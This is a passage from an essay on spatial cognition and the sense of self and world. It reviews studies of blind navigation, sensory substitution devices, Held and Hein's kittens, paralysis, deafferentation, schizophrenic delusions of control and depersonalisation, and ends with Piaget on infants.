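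Haken and Portugali do not list a home base among the patterns they saw in people. But the experimenters had asked people to keep moving, which ruled out long stays, so the experiment can't show whether people in the dark would adopt a home base if they were free to stop.

People also seem to start at the edge of a room, whereas the man in the thought experiment works outwards from a point. *Exploration and navigation in the blind mole rat* describes a similar order in an animal that never sees. The mole rat seems to get a rough idea of the size and perhaps the shape of its surroundings from early exploration, and it takes shortcuts across them only later.

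One reason to start with the walls is that people are bad at walking straight without an outside reference. *Walking straight into circles* (2009) used satellite positioning to track people trying to walk straight for several hours through a forest or the Sahara. They repeatedly walked in circles when they couldn't see the sun, but only veered sometimes when they could. According to Live Science's *Why Do Humans Walk in Circles?*, blindfolded people walk in loops as tight as 20 metres across.

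Someone on such a loop who takes four steps of 70 centimetres turns by about 16° and drifts about 40 centimetres to one side. The blind man would probably still find his chair. After 10 metres, though, he would be facing 57° away from his original direction and standing 4.6 metres to one side. So the direction he chose at the front door is useful for only a few steps at a time, and he needs walls and furniture to correct it.

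### How blind people learn rooms and routes

Mobility instructors teach blind people to explore a room systematically, for example by walking round its walls and then crossing it in parallel lines. Researchers have also seen blind people go from a fixed point, such as the door, to each object and back again, which is close to what the imaginary man does.

Florence Gaunet and Catherine Thinus-Blanc compared people blind from early in life, people who lost their sight later, and blindfolded sighted people as they explored a space containing several objects. Some participants walked a circuit, going from one object to the next until they were back at the first. Others walked back and forth between pairs of objects and tended to be better at noticing when the experimenters had moved something. People blind from early in life more often walked the circuit.

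Geometry may explain why a circuit works less well. Four objects form six pairs, and a circuit covers only four of them. If neighbouring objects are 2 metres apart, the four could be at the corners of a square or of a squashed diamond. Walking between two opposite objects shows which it is. A person who tracked every turn exactly could work this out from the circuit alone, but that is difficult without sight.

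Hersh's *Route Learning by Blind and Partially Sighted People* draws on interviews with 100 people, 20 each from France, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Most kept to routes they knew and, rather than explore alone, wanted someone to go with them the first time or first few times they travelled a new one. They were happy to learn from friends or relatives who knew which landmarks to point out. One said, "When you have been twice you know everything", though others needed more practice.

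Some of the interviews concern streets, and crossing a road is more dangerous than finding one's way around a flat. But people also need help indoors. One interviewee wanted an instructor's advice on getting around a new building. In 2015 Stacy Branham and Shaun Kane reported on interviews in the homes of ten pairs of close companions, one blind and one sighted, who worked together to make their homes accessible. Unlike the imaginary man, a blind person who shares a home can ask whether someone moved a missing chair.

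Giudice, in *Navigating without Vision*, describes daring a sighted friend to walk blindfolded to a supermarket a few blocks away. The friend gave up before the end of the first block. Giudice compares travelling with a cane or a guide dog to walking in a fog so thick that one can see only five feet. These aids help people avoid obstacles but don't reveal the size of a room or where things are beyond the person's path.

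As in the thought experiment, people can learn a layout by moving and touching, slowly and consciously at first. But the thought experiment omits how much they learn from others, and it may exaggerate the contrast between touch and sight. Mukhopadhyay held that the blind man builds his model consciously, while the visual model forms automatically. But several of the people Hersh interviewed said that a route becomes routine after a few trips, and one said that "it becomes automatic". Whether people build the model consciously may depend more on practice than on which sense they use.

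Another interviewee seems to have learned routes partly as a map and partly as a list of movements and sensations. This person could usually reverse a route but said it was better to walk it, because some of the landmarks were different on the way back. Someone with a complete map could follow any route backwards at once, whereas someone with only a list such as "walk ten steps, feel a gate, turn left" would not know what came next in the other direction.

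### Blind from birth and blind later in life

The man in the thought experiment could see until recently, so his model of the home might depend on what he learned by sight. People who have never seen are a better test of what a person can learn through touch and movement.

Researchers often ask whether blind people think of places egocentrically, in relation to themselves, or allocentrically, in relation to other objects. An egocentric question might be which piece of furniture is nearest to the person, and an allocentric one might be which is nearest to the bed. In 2014 Tina Iachini and colleagues tested both kinds of judgement in people blind from birth, people who had lost their sight later and sighted people in blindfolds, after they had learned the positions of objects. All three groups did better on the egocentric questions. People blind from birth had more trouble with the allocentric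 questions than the other two groups, especially in a space they had to walk around.

In 2013 Achille Pasqualotto and colleagues had people explore a room-sized arrangement of objects. Those blind from birth were better than the other groups at judging directions along the route they had taken, but worse at judging directions between objects in the arrangement as a whole.

But in Tinti, Adenzato and colleagues' *Visual experience is not necessary for efficient survey spatial cognition*, people blind from birth outperformed blindfolded sighted people on four tasks that required a map-like representation. In a second experiment, people who lost their sight later in life also outperformed the sighted group, and did not differ significantly from those blind from birth.

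Differences in experience may explain some of the disagreement. A blindfolded sighted person has little practice travelling without sight, while many blind people do it every day. Hersh points out that blind children generally have fewer chances to explore than sighted children, and cites a study in which blind schoolchildren built more accurate models of their school as they became better at getting around it alone. The link could also arise because children who are good at learning layouts travel more. Giudice attributes much of the supposed disadvantage of blindness to poor training, overprotective attitudes and lack of access to information rather than to the loss of sight itself. He also notes that only 5–10% of people who are legally blind in the United States see nothing at all, so studies of totally blind people provide little evidence about the rest.

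These results are a problem for any view on which people need a good allocentric map to have a sense of an objective world. Frith argues that people experience the world as objective because they represent things in relation to one another. If the accuracy of those representations mattered much, people who find large allocentric layouts hard should be less sure that the world exists independently of them, but there is no sign that they are. A person who can't say whether the kitchen is north or east of the bedroom still takes the kitchen to be there. To think of a thing as independent, people seem to need only some way of thinking that it is somewhere, even if they are vague about where.

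### Seeing through the skin

Touch normally detects only what is in contact with the body, so it is hard to explain how people could come to perceive distant things through it. Psychologists use the term "distal attribution" for taking a stimulus at the surface of the body to come from an object farther away.

In the 1960s the American neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita began testing a device that made this possible. A video camera sent a coarse image to 400 vibrators, arranged in a 20 by 20 grid in the back of a chair. Each vibrator responded to the light in one part of the image, so a bright square in front of the camera produced a square of vibration on the user's back.

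*Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution* (Briscoe, 2015) quotes a 1970 report on the device by Benjamin White, Bach-y-Rita and others. People found it very hard to identify shapes when the camera was fixed, but learned to do so quickly when they could turn it themselves. They described "feelings on their backs" when the camera was fixed and "externally localized objects in front of them" when they moved it. Trained users were startled when the pattern on their backs suddenly grew, because something seemed to be rushing towards them.

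Two later experiments complicate this apparently strong evidence that acting is necessary for perceiving an external world. The people White and colleagues asked to identify shapes knew there was something in front of the camera. In 1986 William Epstein and colleagues, including Bach-y-Rita, gave people a similar device without telling them what it did. The participants noticed that the vibration changed with their movements, but generally did not conclude that it came from a distant object.

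Malika Auvray and colleagues repeated the test in 2005 with 60 people and a device that turned images from a head-mounted camera into sound. Some participants' movements affected the sound and others' did not, and some could handle an object in front of the camera. Participants rated seven possible explanations of what they were hearing, before and after they could block the camera's view with an obstacle. In all conditions they could work out that their movements and the sound were linked, but they less often inferred a space or an object beyond themselves.

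### Inferring a cause

Briscoe's explanation of why controlling the camera helps is based on the idea that the brain is always trying to infer the most probable cause of its input. Normally, when someone feels something on their back, an object is touching them. If the camera is fixed, nothing counts against contact as the cause. If the pattern changes whenever the person turns the camera, contact becomes much less likely, because people can't ordinarily change what touches their back by moving a camera.

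An example with invented numbers shows why this may not be enough for distal attribution. Suppose an uninformed user considers three explanations: something is touching them, the machine is simply reacting to their movements, or the machine is responding to a scene in front of them. The pattern shifts each time they turn their head. That is 90% likely under either explanation involving the machine, but only 10% likely if something is touching them.

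| Explanation | Before moving | After three turns of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Something is touching me | 90% | 1% |
| The machine reacts to my movements | 9% | 89% |
| The machine responds to a scene | 1% | 10% |

The user is now almost certain that the sensation depends on their movements but probably still doesn't believe in an object, which is roughly what the two experiments found. More head movements won't help them decide whether the machine responds to a scene or only to movement, because both explanations predict the same thing. Putting a hand in front of the camera could help. The pattern might be 90% likely to change if the machine responds to a scene, and 10% likely if it responds only to movement. If the pattern changed, the odds would then be about even, and if it changed again on a second test, they would be 9 to 1 in favour of the scene. Telling the user at the outset that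 the device has a camera would have a similar effect.

The example is about conscious reasoning, whereas Briscoe's account is about processes people are unaware of. Someone may reason correctly that there is an object in front of them and still feel only a buzzing on their back.

Briscoe's other reason why control helps is that the user needs to know where the camera is pointing. The pattern on the skin shows where something is in the image, not where it is relative to the body:

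direction from the body = direction of the camera + position in the image.

If the camera points 30° to the left and the object appears 10° to the right of the middle of the image, the object is 20° to the left. Someone who doesn't know where the camera is pointing can't work out the object's direction. People who turn the camera themselves can tell where it is pointing from efference copies of their commands and from proprioception. But Briscoe thinks that passive users could in principle get the same information some other way, and that it would be just as useful to them.

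### The sensorimotor reading

Susan Hurley and Alva Noë interpret the same device differently. They hold that users must move actively to acquire practical knowledge of how their sensations depend on their movements. When a user walks towards an object, the pattern on the skin grows, and when the user turns the camera to the right, the pattern shifts to the left. The same rules hold for an image on the retina. Hurley and Noë think users come to perceive through the device in a way that resembles sight by mastering these rules.

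Whether the experience resembles sight is a separate question from whether people take its source to be outside them. Briscoe cites a 2006 study in which Ron Kupers and colleagues trained people for a week with a device that stimulates the tongue, then applied magnetic pulses to their visual cortex. Three people blind from early in life and one who lost their sight later felt tingling on the tongue, while sighted people who trained in blindfolds saw flashes of light. This suggests that the experience can remain like touch in some respects, even if skilled users locate objects at a distance.

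The two readings disagree about what someone could learn from a camera that another person moves. Suppose an assistant turns the camera while the user holds the assistant's wrist to know where it is pointing. On Briscoe's account, the user should be able to learn to perceive a scene, but Hurley and Noë's account implies that the user would not acquire the relevant practical knowledge. Briscoe cites no experiment that tests this, though he mentions that some sighted people spontaneously described two rods on a turntable that rotated by itself as moving in depth the first time they felt the display through the device. Experiments with prisms, in which even people who kept still adapted to a shifted view, also support his reading.

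The results with uninformed users also seem to favour Briscoe. These users noticed how the stimulation depended on their movements, but often did not attribute it to an object. A defender of Hurley and Noë could fairly reply that noticing this link is not enough, because people need practice to master the rules that connect movement and stimulation. But if people master the rules only after they have come to believe in an object, it is hard to see how mastery could produce the belief.

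### One light, one vibrator

Simpler devices make it easier to see what movement contributes. In 2010 Joshua Siegle and William Warren put a light sensor on each participant's index finger and connected it to a single vibrator on their back, which came on when the finger pointed at a light. Blindfolded participants swept their arms back and forth and judged the distance to a light placed somewhere along a 193-centimetre track.

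One vibrator that is either on or off carries no information about distance by itself, but a moving arm can supply it. Suppose you point straight ahead at the light, then move your hand 40 centimetres to the right. If you now have to point 21.8° to the left to find the light, its distance is

40 ÷ tan 21.8° ≈ 100 centimetres.

If your sense of the angle is off by up to 2° either way, your estimate of the distance can fall anywhere from 91 to 111 centimetres. For a light 2 metres away, the same error gives estimates from 1.7 to 2.4 metres. So distance judgements depend heavily on how well people know the position of their own arm.

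Siegle and Warren asked some participants to attend to the light's position and others to attend to the vibration and their arm. Those who attended to the light improved much more with practice. The researchers concluded that people need to find what stays the same through all the movements, the place where the lines of pointing cross, and do not need to learn how their sensations change with each movement. On this explanation, participants could also learn if an experimenter moved their arm, as long as they could feel where it was, because the lines would cross in the same place.

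The French researcher Charles Lenay and colleagues had used a similar arrangement in the 1990s, with one light sensor on a finger and one vibrator. After some practice, people could find a light's direction and approximate distance by moving their arm and wrist. When they kept still, they could tell only whether the vibrator was on.

In *Perceiving at a distance*, Lenay (2021) now thinks that such regularities are not enough to explain the experience of something at a distance. Judging that a light is a metre away differs from experiencing it as separated from oneself by a space. A space includes places where one could be and routes one could take, all present at once, although one is in only one place at any moment. Lenay argues that a creature whose movements and sensations simply follow one another may be heading towards something, but only an outside observer can compare its path with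 the paths it did not take. A theory of the experience must explain how those other possibilities exist for the creature itself.

Lenay looks for the answer in encounters between people. In a 2009 experiment, Auvray, Lenay and John Stewart had pairs of blindfolded people move along a line in a virtual space. A device touched each person's finger whenever they met something, which could be a fixed object, their partner, or a lure that copied their partner's movements at a constant distance. Only the partner could feel them too. Participants clicked when they thought they had met their partner. About 66% of clicks were on the partner, 23% on the lure and 11% on the fixed object.

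However, each time participants met the lure, they were about as likely to click as when they met the partner. They clicked on the partner more often mainly because two people who had met both turned back to find each other, so they kept meeting. The pair therefore found each other reliably even though neither could clearly tell a partner from a lure. This is good evidence that interaction can solve a problem neither person solves alone. It is less clear that interaction gives either of them a notion of distance, or of an object that nobody is touching. Lenay proposes studying what happens as the two people begin to lose contact.

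### A belt that points north

A belt can give people information about direction that none of their senses normally provides. In 2005 Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues described one with 13 vibrators around the waist. Only the vibrator closest to north is active at any time. If the wearer faces north and turns 90° to the right, the vibration moves from the stomach to the left side, but its direction relative to the room stays the same.

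The belt could help someone avoid walking in circles. Its vibrators are about 28° apart, so a person walking a loop 20 metres across would feel the vibration move to the next vibrator roughly every 5 metres. The belt would work just as well for someone in a wheelchair.

Four people wore the belt for six weeks. It affected the behavior of all four, but only two reported a marked change in what they experienced. In a later study, reported by Kai Kaspar and colleagues in 2014, nine people wore a belt with more vibrators for seven weeks. They described changes in how they perceived space, while people who trained without a belt did not. The wearers knew what the belt was for, so expectation may explain some of the changes they described.

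The belt is interesting because it gives wearers a direction that stays fixed while they turn, but no information about the objects around them. Some wearers apparently came to experience the vibration as information about the world and not just a buzz at the waist, although it did not come from a distant object the way light comes from a lamp.

### Kittens in a carousel

The most famous evidence that perception requires action comes from an experiment on ten pairs of kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963. Most of the kittens lived in the dark except for three hours a day, when the researchers put them in a cylinder with striped walls. One kitten of each pair walked in a harness attached to one end of a pivoted bar, and the other rode in a basket at the other end. Whenever the walking kitten moved, the bar moved the passenger in the same way, so the two saw much the same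 things.

The researchers then lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws. They also put it between a shallow drop and what looked like a deep one, with glass over both. The kittens that had walked stretched out their paws and always chose the shallow side. The kittens that had been carried did neither reliably. Held and Hein concluded that an animal learns to guide its movements by sight only if its own movements change what it sees.

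The passenger kittens weren't completely passive, since they could change what they saw by moving their heads. They also spent hours in baskets where moving their legs didn't change their view, and they may have learned to ignore the connection between the two. A kitten in a basket among stripes also has little reason to pay attention. Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that couldn't walk but had toy cars to watch later avoided the deep side. This suggests that kittens may need something worth looking at more than they need to walk.

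Held and Hein had partly answered the worry about motivation in a 1970 experiment with E. C. Gower. Each kitten looked through one eye while it walked and through the other while it rode. Later it could guide its movements by sight with the eye it had used while walking, but not with the other. If boredom or fear explained the failure, the kitten should have done badly with both eyes. Still, it may have paid less attention while it rode.

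The tests also measured whether kittens could use sight to guide their paws, which is not the same as whether they could see that one side was deeper. Noë would reject that distinction because he thinks perceiving partly consists in such skills. Those who accept it can say the passengers saw the drop but did not know what to do about it. The passengers passed the tests after two days of moving freely in the light, which is remarkably quick if they had lacked all idea of depth until then.

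### Walking and being wheeled

In a study published in 2013, Elizabeth Chrastil and William Warren had people learn the locations of eight objects in a virtual maze. Some people walked through it in a headset, some rode through it in a wheelchair and some watched a video. In each group, some people chose their own route and others did not. To test what they had learned, the researchers removed the maze and asked people to walk straight from one object to where they remembered another.

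People who had only watched the video did slightly better than chance. Those in the wheelchair did no better, although they could feel themselves turning and speeding up. Those who had walked were significantly more accurate about direction. Choosing the route made no difference in any group.

This counts against the idea that the man in the wheelchair would learn his home as well as a man on foot. But the advantage of walking did not come from deciding where to go, which seems to be the part of acting closest to being an agent. People who walk where someone else directs them still send commands to their legs and feel their legs move. Either the commands or the sensations could have improved their sense of direction, and the experiment could not separate the two. That would require studying people who can move their limbs without feeling them, or feel their limbs without being able to move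 them.

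## Patients with disturbed movement, sensation or sense of agency

Some people can move their limbs without feeling them, and others are paralysed but still have sensation. Still others move and feel normally but believe that someone else is controlling them. These conditions offer another way to test whether the idea of a self who acts and the idea of an independent world depend on each other.

### A room that moves with the eyes

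*False perception of motion in a patient who cannot compensate for eye-movements* (Haarmeier et al., 1997) describes a man with damage to visual areas on both sides of the brain. When his eyes follow a moving object, he sees the stationary surroundings move as fast as his eyes are turning, apparently because his brain does not compensate for the eye movement.

Healthy people do not fully allow for the image motion either. *Does Chronic Idiopathic Dizziness Reflect an Impairment of Sensory Predictions of Self-Motion?* reports that they allowed for 78% of it on average in one experiment and 85% in another. People with unexplained dizziness did not differ reliably, at 93% and 85%.

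Suppose your eyes follow a bird to the right at 10° per second, and the image of the trees behind it slides to the left at the same speed. If your visual system compensates for 85% of this motion, the trees will seem to drift left at 1.5° per second. To Haarmeier's patient, the trees would seem to move left at the full 10° per second, and would look still only if they moved with the bird.

The man has lost part of what makes the world look stable. Haarmeier and colleagues describe a fault in how he perceives motion, not in how he experiences himself, which suggests that this kind of stability can fail while the sense of agency survives. But a single case can prove that one ability survives the loss of another only if researchers test both. Researchers thoroughly tested L.M., a woman who lost most of her ability to see motion. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision*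 compares her results on many tasks with those of healthy people. For example, knowing in advance which way something will move improves healthy people's performance by about 20% but did not help her. Nobody seems to have tested Haarmeier's patient's sense of agency in comparable detail.

The same damage can also affect people differently. Some people who have lost the balance organs of both ears see their surroundings bounce when they move, and others do not. *Functional impact of bilateral vestibular loss and the unexplained complaint of oscillopsia* (2024) found that those who complained of the bouncing were quicker to start eye jumps. A researcher who had met only one such patient could have concluded either that people need the balance organs to see their surroundings as stable or that they don't, depending on the patient.

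### Trying to look while paralysed

People with partly paralysed eye muscles often see the room jump when they try to look to one side. The results are more complicated when the paralysis is complete.

In 1976 John Stevens and colleagues reported what people see when they are fully paralysed and awake. Three of the researchers were their own subjects, according to *Highly cited publications on vision in which authors were also subjects?* (Agaoglu, 2020). During complete paralysis in a lit room, the surroundings seemed to be in a different place without having visibly moved, and the experience was "not necessarily visual in nature", according to *Visual experiences during paralysis* (Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011).

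Whitham and colleagues then studied six volunteers. A drug paralysed all their muscles, a ventilator breathed for them, and researchers held their eyelids open. In a lit room, the volunteers tried to look back and forth between two people standing to their left and right. Only one saw the room move. Four said that whichever face they tried to look at became as clear as if they were looking straight at it.

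In darkness, six people tried to look away from a tiny light about a metre in front of them. Four saw the light move in the direction they were trying to look, though one saw this only when trying to look at the people they remembered standing nearby. Three could steer the light well enough to draw circles and triangles with it.

The reports of clear faces show how wrong people can be about their own experience, since one volunteer could read only a few words in the middle of a sentence the researchers held up. The volunteers also knew that the researchers would ask whether the light had moved, and they gave their reports only after waking from sedation. But it is hard to see how expectation alone would let someone draw a spiral with a light that was not moving.

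Whitham and colleagues think the command competes with other evidence about whether the eyes have moved. In a lit room, the unchanging view and the receptors in the eye muscles both indicate that the eyes are still, and they usually outweigh the command. In the dark there is much less to see, so the command has more influence. Alternatively, some volunteers in the lit room may have merely shifted their attention to the faces without sending a full command to their eyes.

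One volunteer later had one eye paralysed by an anaesthetic before surgery. With the other eye covered, the room seemed to move when the volunteer tried to look to one side, although it had seemed still during full paralysis. The covered eye could still turn, so its muscles would have signalled a movement. An earlier study that paralysed and numbed one eye found no such effect, so this result needs repeating.

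Limbs seem to follow a similar pattern. *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* describes an experiment in which Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves while staying fully conscious. When they tried to bend their fingers, they felt great effort and a slight movement in the opposite direction. Whitham and colleagues cite other experiments in which people whose limb was both numb and paralysed felt it move as they intended.

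| What is paralysed | Evidence that nothing moved | What people experience |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes, in a lit room | The view and the eye muscles | The room usually stays still |
| Both eyes, in the dark | One point of light and the eye muscles | The light usually moves as intended |
| One eye, with the other covered | The view | The room moved, in one person |
| A limb that still has feeling | The limb's own receptors | Effort, and slight movement the wrong way |
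| A limb that is also numb | Almost nothing | The limb moves as intended |

So a command can make people experience a movement that did not happen, mostly when they have little evidence against it. This supports the view that people infer their own movements from several signals, of which the command is only one.

### Paralysis as an objection

Some philosophers have used paralysis as an objection to theories on which perceiving is a kind of acting. Whitham's volunteers could not move, yet their vision seemed normal to them, and they still experienced the room as full of other people.

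The objection counts against the view that people must be moving to see an external world. It is weaker against O'Regan and Noë, because a paralysed adult still knows how input would change with movement. Whitham and colleagues suggest how this knowledge could explain the moving light. Someone who knows how to look to the right expects doing so to shift the light to the left of their view. When the light stays in the middle, they take it to have moved with their gaze.

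The volunteers' view was not perfectly still either, because someone held the light by hand and nobody had clamped the volunteers' heads. Whitham and colleagues think these small movements explain why the image hardly faded, whereas an image fixed on the retina normally fades. Vision seems to need some change in its input, but other people can supply it.

Someone whose eyes had never moved would be a stronger test. *Saccades without eye movements* (Gilchrist, Brown and Findlay, 1997) describes a woman, A.I., who was born unable to move her eyes. Her vision was surprisingly normal, and she read quickly by moving her head, which jumped and paused much as other people's eyes do. *Using the eye-movement system to control the head* (Gilchrist, Brown and colleagues) compares her with other people on four standard tests, including one in which people must look away from something that suddenly appears.

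The case of A.I., a patient who could not move her eyes, shows that eye movements are not necessary for learning to see a stable world. Defenders of action-based theories can accept this, because turning the head changes the view in much the same way. Her case may even support their theories, since she came to use head movements in place of eye movements. But she could still move most of her body, so her case does not show what someone who had never moved at all would perceive.

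### Moving without feeling

In 1971 an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that gave Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old Englishman, touch and proprioception below the neck. His muscles still worked, and he could feel pain and temperature. At first he could not control his limbs, but he taught himself to sit, stand and eventually walk by watching his body and planning each movement. He fell if the lights went out while he was standing.

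Waterman's case suggests that an adult can do by sight much of the sorting that Gapenne assigned to proprioception, if he pays attention. There is no sign that the rooms he walked through came to seem less independent of him. But he had 19 years' experience of rooms before he fell ill, so we can learn little from his case about how anyone acquires the notion of an independent world.

Ginette Lizotte, a Canadian woman with a similar loss, took part in a version of the experiment in which a computer bends the line that people are drawing. Pierre Fourneret and colleagues reported in 2002 that she corrected for the bend by sight, as other people do. As the bend grew, the others noticed that their hand was not going where the line went. She never noticed, though she found the task tiring. Her commands and sight were enough to get the line to the target, but apparently not enough for her to notice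 that something was interfering. She was less aware of her own action than other people were of theirs, but the line and the screen presumably looked as external to her as to anyone.

People with locked-in syndrome have the opposite problem. They can feel and think but can move only their eyelids and eyes, often just up and down. The cause is usually a stroke in the brainstem. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book, published in 1997, by blinking when an assistant reached the right letter. He describes the hospital, his visitors and the nearby beach as going on without him. He felt trapped in his body but remained convinced that there was a world outside it.

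In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer reliably control even his eyes. Surgeons had put electrodes into parts of his brain that normally produce movement, and a computer turned the activity there into a tone. He learned to raise or lower the tone to choose letters, and used them to ask for particular food and music, among other things. So he could still act on his surroundings, and had learned a new relation between output and input without using any muscles. This fits Mukhopadhyay's emphasis on the exchange between output and input, but the man had formed his notions of self and world long before his illness.

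### Thoughts and movements that seem to be someone else's

Some people with schizophrenia feel that another person or force is moving their body or putting thoughts into their mind. Psychiatrists call the first belief a delusion of control and the second "thought insertion". *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions* (Frith, 2005) quotes a patient who says that his own hand picks up the pen, but says of his hand and fingers, "I don't control them". In a survey of 100 people with schizophrenia who heard voices, 46 also reported inserted thoughts, according to *Fractured Phenomenologies* (Langland-Hassan, 2008).

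The standard explanation started with Irwin Feinberg, who treated thinking as the most complex kind of movement. If movements come with a corollary discharge, thoughts may too, and a thought that lacked one would seem to come from outside. The psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman proposed in 1986 that the voices patients hear are their own inner speech, which seems foreign because it does not fit what they planned to say. In Frith's version, patients predict the results of their movements badly, so active movements feel passive.

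Several experiments support the idea that something is wrong with prediction. Patients with delusions of control say their own touch feels as intense as someone else's, and the parietal cortex, which is involved in sensing the body, is unusually active when they move. In 2005 Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues found that patients pressed less hard than healthy people in the force-matching task, and so matched the force more accurately. Langland-Hassan also cites studies by Judith Ford and Daniel Mathalon in which many patients lacked the usual dampening of the auditory cortex, both when speaking aloud and when speaking silently to themselves.

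Other predictions are intact. Frith (2005) reports that patients tighten their grip in time when they pick something up. When they draw circles while a computer distorts what they see, they adjust their hand as well as other people do but are less aware of the distortion. Frith concludes that the fault appears only when patients must attend consciously to what they are doing. If so, corollary discharge has not failed in general, and some abilities that depend on it should be normal.

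The most important result for the link between self and world comes from a 2005 eye-movement study by Axel Lindner, Haarmeier and colleagues. Patients followed a target with their eyes while the background moved, and those with delusions of influence were more likely to attribute the resulting image motion to their surroundings. A disturbed sense of agency and a less stable perception of the world thus occurred together in the same people.

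This is the kind of connection we would expect if the thesis were true. But poor prediction could cause both problems without either notion depending on the other. The case of Haarmeier's earlier patient, who made no allowance for his eye movements at all, is a reason to doubt that this loss alone produces delusions. Most patients in these studies also take antipsychotic drugs, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the illness.

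Patients with these delusions also keep the notion of an independent world, but they believe that someone in it did more than that person actually did. This error is to be expected if the brain treats whatever it fails to predict as external.

### Why patients blame someone

An unpredicted movement might feel like a twitch or a spasm, but it is less obvious why it should seem to be caused by a particular agent. *Implicit Timing as the Missing Link between Neurobiological and Self Disorders* mentions patients who blame God, the television or extraterrestrials.

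Frith (2005) accepts that the missing prediction cannot explain this. People with damage to the parietal cortex also predict their movements badly, but they do not develop delusions of control. After certain other brain injuries, people may find one hand grabbing doorknobs or scribbling against their wishes. They say something is wrong with the hand and try to hold it back. Patients with delusions of control, by contrast, make the movements they intended and do not try to stop them.

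Frith's solution is that patients are also too ready to see agents at work. Some evidence comes from patients with delusions of persecution, who see intentions in the movements of abstract shapes where other people see none.

An example with invented numbers shows why both problems may be necessary. Suppose a person's arm rises and the movement feels passive, and that this feeling is 20 times as likely if the person did not raise the arm as if they did.

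| | I did it | Someone else did it | It just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expectations | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| The same, after the movement feels passive | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| Expecting agents everywhere | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| The same, after the movement feels passive | 22% | 73% | 5% |

Someone with faulty prediction but ordinary expectations about agents concludes that their arm moved by itself, like the person with the wayward hand. Someone who predicts normally but expects agents everywhere still thinks that they raised their own arm. Another agent becomes the most likely explanation only when faulty prediction is combined with an expectation of agents everywhere. The example does not explain why a patient settles on one agent rather than another, or why they keep believing it when everyone around them disagrees.

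Frith also relied on early reports that intentional binding is exaggerated in schizophrenia, but later results conflict. *Errors or Adaptations?*, a 2026 critical review, describes a study by Rossetti and colleagues that found reduced or absent binding, and notes that depression, which is common in schizophrenia, also reduces binding. *Altered sense of agency in schizophrenia* (2024) found no overall difference between patients and healthy people, although the heartbeat affected binding in opposite ways in the two groups.

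Patients with schizophrenia and healthy people differ more clearly in when they report deciding to move. *Timing of the Sense of Volition in Patients With Schizophrenia* asked people to move whenever they liked and to report when they decided to move and when they moved. Healthy people reported deciding 100 milliseconds before they actually moved and moving 19 milliseconds before, a gap of 81 milliseconds. Patients reported deciding 19 milliseconds before and moving 7.4 milliseconds before, a gap of about 12 milliseconds. A decision that seems to come at the same time as the movement may not seem to cause it.

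A 2014 meta-analysis by Ji-Won Hur and colleagues pooled 25 studies of the basic sense of self in schizophrenia. Patients differed from healthy people by about half a standard deviation, a moderate difference, but the tasks vary so much that the pooled figure is hard to interpret. *Agency in schizophrenia and autism*, a 2023 review, found 24 studies of agency in schizophrenia, some using time estimates and others asking people directly what they controlled.

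### Thoughts as a special case

Extending the account to thoughts raises another difficulty, because a thought does not seem to produce any sensation for the brain to compare with a prediction.

The best reply is that much thinking is inner speech. If silent speech affects the auditory cortex, as Ford and Mathalon found, a corollary discharge has a sensory response to reduce. But some patients describe their voices as soundless, and in one study of 26 patients, 11 placed their voices nearer to "inside the head" than outside it. Hearing an inserted thought may therefore be quite unlike hearing someone speak.

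Langland-Hassan argues that the brain need not compare anything. A command could trigger a filter that removes the expected input, as a film editor might delete every third frame without looking at it. Inserted thoughts would then be inner speech that the filter had missed. This account is simpler, but the filter still needs some sensory input to remove, so the account does not explain thoughts without any sensory character.

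Langland-Hassan also objects to the popular idea that inserted thoughts merely lack a sense of agency. A tune that runs through your head against your will lacks it too, but you don't attribute the tune to someone else. Two observations count against another proposal, that people disown thoughts that do not fit their beliefs and desires. One woman heard the helpful voices of her dead father and grandmother, who advised her on buying a car. Patients also take the belief that a stranger is inserting thoughts to be their own, though it would fit badly with what most people believed before they fell ill.

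People with inserted thoughts can keep some sense that a thought is theirs while denying that they produced it. One patient described thoughts of killing God that came into "my mind" but belonged to a man called Chris. Even this strange belief requires a notion of the patient's own mind and a notion of a world outside it, where Chris exists.

### When self or surroundings feel unreal

In depersonalisation, people feel detached from themselves, as if they were watching themselves from outside or acting like a robot. In derealisation, their surroundings feel unreal, as if they were in a dream or behind glass. Unlike people with delusions, they know the feeling is misleading. Many people have brief episodes when they are exhausted or frightened, and for some the feeling lasts for years.

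Depersonalization and derealization often occur together, as one would expect if self and world depended on each other, but either can occur alone. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has treated them as a single disorder since 2013, on the grounds that people with mostly one do not seem to differ from people with mostly the other. A person with either or both can receive the diagnosis, so counts of diagnoses do not show how often one occurs without the other.

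In 2005 Mauricio Sierra and colleagues used a statistical analysis to find which complaints rose and fell together in 138 patients. Alienation from surroundings formed a group of its own, apart from strange experiences of the body, emotional numbness and problems with memory. This gives some indication that the complaints do not all come from a single disturbance of self and world, which should have made them rise and fall together. However, the patients were describing feelings that are hard to put into words, and the groups depend partly on how the questionnaire phrased its questions.

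These conditions also show that feeling real is different from being independent. Someone with derealisation may say that the kitchen looks like a stage set, but they still expect to find it there when they come back. Derealisation is a problem for Frith's proposal, in *Sharing the World*, that accurate prediction makes surroundings feel real. People with derealisation usually find their way around and pick up cups as well as anyone, so their predictions must be fairly good. Frith could answer that the feeling depends on more precise prediction than picking up a cup requires.

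Experiments that induce these feelings could show whether one change causes the other. In the mirror-gazing study, only people already prone to dissociation reported a drop in their sense of agency. They also reported a drop in one of the comparison conditions, but it lasted only after mirror-gazing. Mirror-gazing may therefore bring out a tendency that some people already have, and the study does not show that making the world feel strange weakens the sense of agency in general.

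## What infants know of themselves and of independent objects

Researchers have to study infants, not adult patients, to find out how people first acquire the notions of self and world. Much of this research is a response to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget.

Piaget (1955), in *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, argues that newborns do not distinguish themselves from their surroundings. Whatever they see or feel seems to centre on their own activity, but they are not aware that they are the ones acting. He compares them to solipsists, people who believe that only they exist, except that newborns are not yet aware of themselves. By the middle of the second year, children place themselves in a stable world that does not depend on what they do.

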